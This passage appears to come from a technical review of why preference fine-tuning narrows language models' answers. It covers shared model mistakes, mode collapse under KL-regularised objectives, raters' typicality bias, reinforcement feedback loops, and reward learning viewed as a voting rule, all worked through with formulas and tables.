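chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the right answer. The second covers agreement on a wrong one, assuming each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they agree on 80% of the questions, κ is about 0.42. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance predicts, and 1 means complete agreement.

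Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

These results also have a baseline problem, because both studies define chance by assuming that all wrong options are equally tempting, while question writers try to make some of them plausible. People who had never met might also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. Errors in the answer key could inflate agreement too, since two accurate models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Neither study includes a comparison with human mistakes, so the rise in agreement as models become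 more accurate is more informative than the amount of agreement.

Agreement between models can have practical effects even when a question has no correct answer. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers filling the same kind of job, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and good judges should agree about them. But an applicant whom one model underrates will gain less from applying elsewhere if the other models make the same mistake.

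### What makes models alike?

Models could agree because they learned from the same human writing, because developers train them on other models' answers, or because preference fine-tuning rewards the same kind of answer in every model. Jiang and colleagues did not determine the cause, but their experiment with human raters suggests how preference fine-tuning could contribute.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs of answers. Raters often disagreed about which answer was better. The researchers compared the average human judgments with scores from language models, including six reward models. The scores matched human judgments less well when people rated the answers about equally or when raters disagreed with each other. The researchers argue that a reward model can score one of several equally good answers higher than the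 rest, so that training favours it without good reason.

Part of this drop is statistical, because when all the answers have nearly the same average rating, there is little difference to predict, and any judge's scores will match the ratings less well. A fairer test would compare the reward models with a second group of people rating the same answers. The experiment did not train any models, so it cannot show that such errors make different models converge.

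As in the earlier Olmo 3 results, though, much of the narrowing seems to happen before preference fine-tuning. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models on the 100 Infinity-Chat prompts in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* and found that answers from the same model were already very similar after SFT. The prompts with the most uniform answers after SFT almost always had the most uniform answers at the end of training. Qiu and colleagues followed two training pipelines and found that SFT gave models their own habits of presentation, while later stages generally made answers more similar in meaning.

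Fortier and colleagues then looked for the same favourites in base models. When they gave the models a plain sentence to complete with a metaphor, the answers varied. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence to make the text resemble an assistant's reply, each model's answers converged on a few images. The table shows the most common image for each subject and its share of 100 answers.

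| Subject | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

Before any tuning, all three models preferred the same image for doubt, and they also shared a preferred image for language. Different models can therefore converge without preference fine-tuning. The results for time are more ambiguous. Two of the three base models preferred to compare time to a thief, but finished assistants mostly compare it to a river, so later training may have moved some models toward the same image.

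The researchers also tested whether SFT could create a new favourite. They trained the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including one metaphor for each subject. If the model already favoured that metaphor, its share rose to between 48% and 92%. When the example was "time is a sandwich", the model kept writing about rivers. But it adopted the sandwich metaphor after five to seven repetitions, so SFT can introduce a new favourite with enough repetition.

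Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence probably originates in pretraining, but it may not come from human writing. Text collected from the internet now includes chatbot answers, and an opening such as "Sure! Happy to help." may lead a base model to imitate them. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 converged so readily because its pretraining contained more such text. The experiment shows that the favourites exist before tuning, but not whether they came from people or earlier assistants.

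Developers, including Olmo 3's, also train models directly on other models' answers. According to Lambert, open models commonly learn from data generated by closed commercial ones. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a model able to recite its own training data can pass some of it on to models trained on its answers. Two assistants from different companies may therefore have been trained on the same model's answers and picked up habits that came from one company's preference fine-tuning.

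*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that such training can teach a model concepts missing from its own data, but can also make models behave more alike. It is still unclear how much of the present similarity between models comes from this training.

The studies of shared mistakes do not isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning either. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and shared mistakes in models tuned to follow instructions, but that tuning usually includes SFT as well. Preference fine-tuning probably contributes to convergence between models, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. To measure how much it contributes, researchers would need to give several unrelated base models the same SFT on human-written answers, then compare them before and after preference fine-tuning.

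## Why does training concentrate on the most common answers?

Base models are more likely to give some answers than others even before tuning, as the metaphor experiments showed. Preference fine-tuning could preserve, reduce or increase these differences. Its effect depends partly on the objective that training maximises, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. This objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate how perfectly successful training would change the probability of each answer.

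The solution explains why the spread of answers narrows, but doesn't by itself explain why it narrows toward typical ones, because a weak penalty favours whatever earns the highest reward, common or rare. Researchers have proposed a bias in the raters' judgments and a feedback loop during training as further causes.

### The solution of the training objective

For a single prompt, let r(y) be the reward of answer y. Multiply each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

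π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting that expression into the objective makes the reference model cancel out, which leaves

objective = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on the tuned model π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective has a single maximum, at π = π*.

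Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π* as an updated belief. The reference model provides the prior probabilities, and the rewards act as evidence that raises or lowers them. They argue that the penalty keeps reward maximisation from collapsing the distribution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because exp(r(y)/β) is never zero and so every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability.

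This conclusion holds only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. An answer whose probability has fallen to one in a billion is effectively gone too.

### From a slight preference to near certainty

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show how far probabilities can fall by comparing two answers, A and B. Z cancels, so

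π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β)

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability, and 60% of raters prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is then 60/40, or 1.5. Tuning divides the reward gap r(A) − r(B) by β, so the tuned model's ratio of A to B is 1.5 to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the tuned model also splits 60 to 40. At β = 0.1, the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the model gives A about 98% of the time.

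The table shows how often the tuned model gives the raters' favourite.

| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |

GX-Chen and colleagues call β = 0.001 a commonly used value. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better-rewarded answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that gap means raters prefer the better-rewarded answer 52.5% of the time.

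A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving β. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes that scale for rewards learned from comparisons. Automatic checks have no natural scale, and developers usually score a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0.

The objective is designed to produce this concentration. In the 60 to 40 case, a model that always gives A pleases a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time, while a model that matches the raters' split does so 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Varying the answer lowers the average reward unless the answers are exactly tied.

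*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for a model that virtually disregards minority preferences. The paper begins with a 51 to 49 split and no penalty, where the best strategy is always to give the majority's answer. The table shows that a weak penalty has almost the same effect.

Their main explanation, however, is that the reference model gives some answers much higher probability than others. The tuned model reproduces the raters' split only if β = 1 and the reference model gives all the answers equal probability. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, but the reference model gives B 99 times the probability of A. At β = 1, the tuned model chooses A over B only 1.5% of the time, because B started with a much higher probability. The share of A rises to 37% at β = 0.1 and 97% at β = 0.05. GX-Chen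 and colleagues show that two such answers become equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the ratio of reference probabilities, which is about 0.09 here. Both answers are common only in a narrow range around this value. With a stronger penalty, the tuned model mostly gives the answer that was more probable under the reference model, and with a weaker one it mostly gives the answer that most raters prefer.

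To check whether reference models are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues drew two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and calculated each answer's share of the pair's combined probability. The shares were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suggest that length may be responsible. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer texts are almost always far less probable.

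These shares probably exaggerate the problem because they compare two exact texts, while a user cares about the idea or opinion a text expresses. A model can give one long paragraph a tiny probability and still express the same opinion often, in thousands of other wordings.

### Answers that earn the same reward

When two answers have the same reward, the exponential term equals 1 and their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is common with verifiable rewards, because every correct answer gets the same reward.

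Suppose a reference model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 2% of the time and wrong answers the rest of the time. If training removes the errors and reaches the optimum, the two correct answers will have probabilities of 94% and 6%. Both become about three times as common, so the first is still 15 times as common as the second.

Researchers disagree about whether this result is a failure. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution diverse only if all its high-reward answers have high probability, so by their standard the objective is at fault. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) treat almost the same distribution as ideal, because it removes errors and keeps all of the base model's variety among correct answers. They attribute the loss of variety to how training approaches this target.

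The argument concerns the term KL(π ‖ π*) in the objective, where π is the model and π* is the target. This term heavily penalises the model for giving answers that the target excludes, but only mildly for omitting answers that the target includes. Suppose the target gives ten correct answers equal probability and the model uses only one of them. The divergence is then log 10, or about 2.3. With the term weighted by β = 0.001, omitting the other nine answers lowers the objective by only 0.0023, while the reward for a correct answer is 1. The objective is highest when the model uses all ten answers, but the difference is so small that it has almost no effect on training.

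GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a flexible enough model will match its target if training reaches the optimum, whichever form of the divergence it minimises. That may be true, but their experiment suggests that training often doesn't reach the optimum. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to choose 1 or 2 at random, and gave either number the same reward if the reply had the right format. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the base model's ratio between the two numbers, so these runs lost more variety than the formula implies.

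Kruszewski and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a fixed target can produce different amounts of variety depending on how training approaches it. They trained a theorem-proving model toward their ideal distribution with several forms of the divergence. Forms that penalise omissions more heavily produced models that proved more theorems within 256 attempts, while forms close to the usual one gave the highest success rate on a single attempt.

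### Do raters prefer typical answers?

So far, a typical answer has no advantage except the probability it started with. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters give it another. They base this on psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easily processed statements to be truer. If raters react to answers in the same way, the more typical of two equally good answers will tend to win. The researchers call this typicality bias and add it to the reward:

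r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. The noise term ε is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons.

To measure α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and tested whether this predicted which answer in a pair was rated more helpful.

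The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. In both cases, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would win about 59% of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness lowered the estimates to 0.46 and 0.49.

They also examined four other preference datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each and five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 54 to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence because the researchers had no quality ratings for most of these datasets, so the preferred answers may have been more probable simply because they were better. In one of the four, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 made the judgments instead of people.

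Putting the biased reward into the solution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Equally good answers keep their original probability ratios when γ is 1, which is its value without the bias. The bias raises γ above 1, making common answers even more likely relative to rare ones of the same quality. The table applies this to four equally good answers.

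| Answer | Reference model | γ = 2 | γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 68% | 95% |
| Second | 30% | 25% | 4% |
| Third | 15% | 6% | 0.07% |
| Fourth | 5% | 0.7% | 0.0001% |
| Number of equally likely answers with the same collision probability | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The exponent is 2 when α and β are equal, and 6 when α is five times β, for example when α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. With an exponent of 6, the probability of the fourth answer falls from one in twenty to about one in a million, even though that answer is as good as the first.

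The bias could also suppress answers that are better than the common ones. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the fourth answer would have to exceed the first by 1.38 in true quality to become as common. Raters without typicality bias would prefer an answer with that lead 80% of the time. If the actual raters had no such bias, a lead of 0.23 would be enough, and they would prefer the fourth answer 56% of the time. The model thus connects all three claims about the pull toward the median: the spread of answers narrows, it narrows toward typical answers, and some of the best answers are lost.

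### How strong is the evidence for typicality bias?

The HelpSteer test controls for correctness but not for clarity or coherence. One of two equally correct answers can be disorganised or hard to read, and a base model is likely to assign it a lower probability. Some of the measured α may therefore reflect real differences in quality. A stricter test would match pairs on clarity and coherence too.

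The model also assumes that the advantage of typical text grows linearly with its log-probability. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier research in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range. If raters mainly dislike garbled, improbable text, a linear fit will still produce a positive α. That result would not show that they prefer a cliché to a fresh and equally clear alternative, which is the comparison that matters for mode collapse.

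The size of α is another problem. Zhang and colleagues fitted α = 0.57 to the average log-probability per token, but the formula for γ uses the probability of the whole answer. With β = 0.1, using 0.57 directly gives γ = 6.7. For 200-token answers, dividing α by 200 to match the formula gives about 0.003, and γ is then only 1.03. The table above therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how far a real model would narrow.

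The bias can matter even when the exponent is small, because the exponent applies to very large differences in total probability. The 59% preference for the more typical answer corresponds to odds of about 1.4 to 1. At β = 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, as it did with the 60 to 40 split, which multiplies the typical answer's existing lead by about 30.

The derivation also assumes that the reference model, from which training starts, defines typicality. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models, but the reference model is normally an SFT model. If the two models give the highest probability to different answers, the bias will favour answers that are typical of the base model, and the powers of π_ref will no longer combine into one exponent.

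If training only sharpened the distribution, raising the temperature should also bring the variety back. Raising probabilities to the power γ has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, provided the temperature applies to whole answers. A higher temperature didn't restore variety in janus's experiment, but that isn't a clean test, because in practice temperature applies to each token separately, and the model had not gone through RLHF.

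Nik Khah and Bahreini gathered more direct evidence by comparing models at three stages of training (base, SFT and DPO). They used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each version wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured how predictable each family's stories were to the other family's base model.

The table shows the change in average surprise, the negative log-probability per token, compared with the stories from the family's own base model.

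| Family | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | −9.2% | −7.0% |
| Zephyr | −24.9% | −24.0% |

These results support the claim that tuned models move toward typical text, since an unrelated base model predicts their stories more easily. Some of the increase in predictability may come from the removal of incoherent passages. But almost all of it occurred during SFT, and the stories became slightly less predictable after DPO. If raters' typicality bias were the main cause in these models, predictability should have kept rising during DPO, the first stage that uses preferences.

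DPO did, however, make the stories more predictable to the family's own fully tuned model, relative to its base model. This suggests that DPO moved the writing toward a distinct style that wasn't necessarily predictable to other models.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether tuning makes models favour predictable writing more strongly when they act as judges. If it does, models trained on their judgments could acquire the same preference. Each version read pairs of stories by the other family, and the researchers recorded how strongly it favoured one as the better story, adjusting for length and order of presentation.

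Tuning barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. No estimated increase reached one percentage point, but with only ten prompts, the researchers could not rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Human raters may have a typicality bias, but these models did not pick up much of it from their own tuning.

### Why training can go further than the optimum

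The formula for π* describes a model at the optimum, which real training may never reach. In some runs, β also changes during training. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first study to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β to reach it. When the divergence was above the target, each update raised β by up to 2%, and when it was below, β fell. The initial value of β is therefore a poor predictor of where such a run will end.

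Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove its source, because training still moves the model toward the same biased target.

Under the formula, a larger β should preserve more of the variety left after SFT, but in Kirk and colleagues' experiment it reduced diversity.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximising average reward itself causes this concentration. In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers and training reinforces those that earn more than the average reward. The model samples common answers more often, so they receive more reinforcement than rare answers of the same quality and become more common still.

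The researchers express this as an equation for a simplified case in which the model chooses directly among complete answers and there is no penalty. Let p_A and p_B be the current probabilities of two answers, and let a_A and a_B be their advantages, meaning each answer's reward minus the current average reward. The ratio of the probabilities then changes at the rate

d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B

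If two answers are equally good, they have the same advantage, but the more common one has a larger probability p. As long as both answers score above average, the more common one's lead grows.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 40% of the time. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The common answer's update is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the rare one's is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The table shows the result of applying the equation until errors fall to 1%, and compares it with a model that has the same error rate but keeps the original ratio between the correct answers, as π* does.

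| | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| After maximising average reward | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| With the original ratio preserved | 82.5% | 16.5% | 1% |

The rare answer loses more than two thirds of its probability, although it earned the full reward every time the model gave it. This effect differs from typicality bias, since no rater prefers the common answer, and from the effect of a small β, since the two rewards are equal.

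Sinha and colleagues showed the effect in a grid where a program could reach one goal by 35 paths and another by 7, for the same reward. The program found both goals early in training, but by the end it went to the one with 35 paths nearly every time. Something similar could happen in text if a model can express one idea in many more ways than another.

The paper calls such collapse inevitable, even with a KL penalty, but its proof covers only average reward without the penalty. With a penalty, the objective has the solution π*, and once a common answer has gained too much probability, the penalty pushes the model back toward the original ratio. But this push is proportional to β and, for a rare answer, also to that answer's small probability. With a weak penalty and a limited number of steps, a model may collapse long before the penalty can correct it. This would explain why GX-Chen and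 colleagues' models settled on one number when the optimum included both.

The feedback loop also requires some answers to be worse than others. When every remaining answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the equation predicts no further change. In the example above, the common answer's lead grows more and more slowly as the errors disappear. In a real training run, random variation in which answers the model samples could still shift probability from one answer to another.

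Sinha and colleagues trained the language model Gemma 3 4B, with a KL penalty, to propose causal diagrams that fit a set of observations. After ordinary training, the model's samples covered 16% of the valid diagrams. When the researchers cancelled the extra weight on common answers, a method they call inverse probability scaling, coverage rose to 44%. This supports their explanation, but they don't report the untrained model's coverage, so it is unclear how much variety ordinary training had removed. The rewards also came from automatic checks rather than human preferences.

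The feedback loop can't account for all the variety Olmo 3 lost. Nearly all the measured loss of variety occurred during SFT and DPO, which normally train on fixed examples and don't reinforce answers the model samples. The RL-Zero models, which skipped both stages, lost little variety, though they also changed less overall. The loop therefore explains collapse in long reinforcement-learning runs with weak penalties better than it explains most of the uniformity in these finished assistants.

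## Whose answer wins when raters disagree?

When raters split 60 to 40 between two answers, the more popular answer is clear. With three or more answers, the same raters can produce different winners depending on how training combines their judgments, and one possible winner is the median in the strict sense.

Suppose five raters compare explanations that differ only in how technical they are. Their ideal levels are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10, and each rater prefers whichever explanation is closer to their ideal. If a majority vote decides each pair, level 4, the median of the five ideals, beats every other level. The raters at 4, 5 and 10 prefer it to anything simpler, and the raters at 1, 2 and 4 prefer it to anything more technical.

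If the winner were instead the level with the smallest average squared distance from the raters' ideals, it would be the mean, 4.4. If the most demanding rater wanted level 20 instead of 10, the mean would rise to 6.4, but the median would stay at 4. The result of majority voting depends on whether this rater wants something above 4, but not on how far above.

The economist Duncan Black proved the general result, the median voter theorem, in 1948. It applies when the options lie along a line and every voter's preferences are single-peaked, meaning each voter has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every other option in a majority vote.

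A rater who likes both research papers and explanations written for children, but nothing in between, breaks the condition. Answers that differ in several ways at once, such as length, tone and technical level, usually break it too, because they don't lie along one line. Majority preferences can then form a cycle. If three raters rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No answer beats both of the others, so there is no median answer.

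### Reward learning as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard reward learning ranks answers by Borda count, not by majority vote. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

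| Answer | Points from each rater in the 60% | Points from each rater in the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

A wins both of its pairwise votes by 60 to 40, but B wins the Borda count. This is because the majority ranks B second and no one ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, give a short proof that reward learning behaves this way. When the rewards fit the comparisons as well as possible, every answer y satisfies

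average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y over z)

where both averages are over the answers z that raters might see alongside y. The left side is the share of comparisons that y should win according to the rewards. The right side is the share it actually wins, which ranks answers in the same order as Borda points. The left side rises with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward.

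In the example, no three rewards can reproduce all the votes. To match A's 60 to 40 margin over both B and C, the Bradley-Terry formula would require B and C to have equal rewards, but every rater prefers B to C. The best fit gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's, so it predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A. After tuning at β = 0.1, a model that started with A and B equally likely would produce B about 21 times as often as A.

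According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers with narrower but stronger support. Critics object that this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A widely acceptable answer isn't necessarily a typical one, because the base model may rarely give it.

The result also depends on how often raters see C, even though none of them ranks it first. If developers never show C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher reward. If they draw both answers in each comparison at random, B gets a higher reward than A only when C makes up more than 20% of the draws.

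Adding near-duplicate answers can also change the winner. Suppose the five raters with different technical tastes compare explanations at levels 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10. Level 4 wins 65% of its comparisons and level 5 wins 60%. If we add two explanations at levels 5.5 and 5.8, level 5 beats each of them by four votes to one, while level 4 beats them by only three to two. Level 5 now wins 67% of its comparisons and level 4 wins 63%, so level 5 gets the higher reward, even though the raters' tastes haven't changed and level 4 still beats every other level by majority vote. This problem is realistic because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, language models often express one idea in many slightly different ways.

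Developers sometimes collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Reward learning then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win. Under this rule, A wins in the three-answer example and level 4 wins among the technical explanations. This routine step can therefore decide whether training favours a compromise or the majority's favourite, which is the median when preferences are single-peaked. Both rules count an expert's vote the same as anyone else's.

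Raters can also gain by being dishonest, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2.

The equivalence with Borda count assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. A real reward model calculates all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. A particular reward model may therefore rank answers differently from the Borda count.

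### How much satisfaction can this cost?

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose the information lowers satisfaction by 0.05 points for 80% of users and raises it by a full point for the other 20%. Including it would raise average satisfaction by 0.16 points, but 80% of users would prefer the answer without it.

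The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving strong preferences their full weight could let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They score a user's satisfaction u with each answer from 0 to 1, and assume that a user prefers A to B with probability

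σ(s × [u(A) − u(B)])

The number s (β in their paper, but unrelated to the KL penalty) measures how reliably users choose the answer that satisfies them more. At s = 5, a user who is fully satisfied with one answer and not at all with the other chooses the first 99% of the time. The researchers take the highest average satisfaction that any model could reach within the same KL distance of the reference model, and divide it by the average that the tuned model reaches. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take.

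If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

This bound is 1.08 at s = 1 and about 2.5 at s = 5. Some loss is unavoidable because σ flattens, so a very strong preference changes the votes only slightly more than a fairly strong one. The distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this bound when KL divergence is not limited, but Gölz and colleagues show that it can grow exponentially with s when there is a limit.

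The proof uses three answers: a favourite, a passable answer and a niche answer. At s = 10, for example, nearly all users might rate them 1, 0.1 and 0, while 0.02% of users rate the niche answer 1 and the others 0. If almost every comparison includes the favourite, the other two nearly always lose to it. But the niche answer loses slightly less often because a few users prefer it, so it gets a higher reward than the passable answer.

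That would do no harm if the tuned model could give the favourite. But suppose the reference model almost never gives it, and the KL limit prevents tuning from making it common. Of the other two answers, the tuned model then gives the niche one. Average satisfaction is about 0.0002, roughly one five-hundredth of the 0.1 that the passable answer would have given.

The example works only because the preference data consist mostly of an answer that the reference model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the data match the model's answers. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, answer that question for a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. They find that the mismatch causes the exponential loss. When the answers in the preference data have the same distribution as the reference model's, the distortion of RLHF is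 within a constant factor of the best possible. According to the paper's plain-language summary, the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

This is more reassuring for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers, as Ouyang and colleagues did, than for those who reuse comparisons of other models' answers. Both papers also measure average satisfaction, which can be high even if a small group gets nothing it wants.

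Gölz and colleagues recommend Nash learning from human feedback, which reaches the best possible distortion even when there is a mismatch. It finds a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in pairwise comparisons, rather than giving each answer a reward. When majority votes form a cycle, the result is a mix of the answers in that cycle. But when one answer beats all the others and the KL limit allows it, Nash learning always gives that answer, which would be A in the three-answer example and level 4 among the technical explanations. It can therefore improve average satisfaction without preserving variety.

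### Different answers for different groups

These limits apply to a model that treats all users alike. Suppose half of users want only answer A and the other half want only answer B. Always giving A satisfies half of them, and so does choosing between A and B at random. A model can satisfy everyone if it has information about which answer each user wants.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use this idea in a training method that accounts for the groups each user belongs to. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the best single policy for the worst-served group would have made that group 28% more satisfied. Under the new method, the figure was 8%. The method requires data on each user's groups, and it has no advantage in the worst case if those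 groups don't help predict what the user wants.

Small groups are harder to serve because they supply little data. MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group and maximises the reward of the worst-off group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) tested this method on film reviews, where a majority of raters preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the raters before the method served it roughly as well as the majority. The paper's own method improved results for small groups by learning what all raters have in common from the whole dataset, and using each group's own data only to learn how that group differs.

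### Do reward models recognise disagreement?

A reward model could limit the damage by giving two answers nearly equal rewards when raters are divided. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models do this, using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. They counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

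Most of these disagreements were not mistakes. In samples the researchers examined by hand, differences in how much detail raters wanted contributed to about 40% of cases, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. Other disagreements came from formatting, taste, refusals or unclear prompts.

The researchers then trained reward models on each dataset. One of these models was trained on labels that combined the raters' judgments, and it predicted ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows the average gap between the rewards this model gave to the two answers in a pair.

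| Raters' judgment of the pair | Gap in reward |
|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
| Disagreed | 1.22 |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |

The reward model gave the two responses in a pair somewhat closer scores when raters disagreed. But when raters had strong and opposite preferences, the gap between the scores was still 85% as large as when they agreed. Training on each rater's judgment separately didn't solve the problem, because it also reduced the gap for pairs that raters agreed on.

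A reward model can represent disagreement if it predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that such models were better at distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a similar idea on data collected under two sets of instructions, one asking raters to prefer helpful answers and the other harmless ones. An ordinary reward model trained on this data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs built from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Judging each answer by the low end of a predicted range cut this to 13% and lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons by only two percentage points.

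### Can users still get another point of view?

Many contested pairs concern length or layout, and a user who dislikes the default can ask for something else. Disagreements about values are more serious. Karouzos and colleagues found large losses of variety on disputed questions, but they measured only what models say by default. A model that usually takes one side might still argue the other well when asked.

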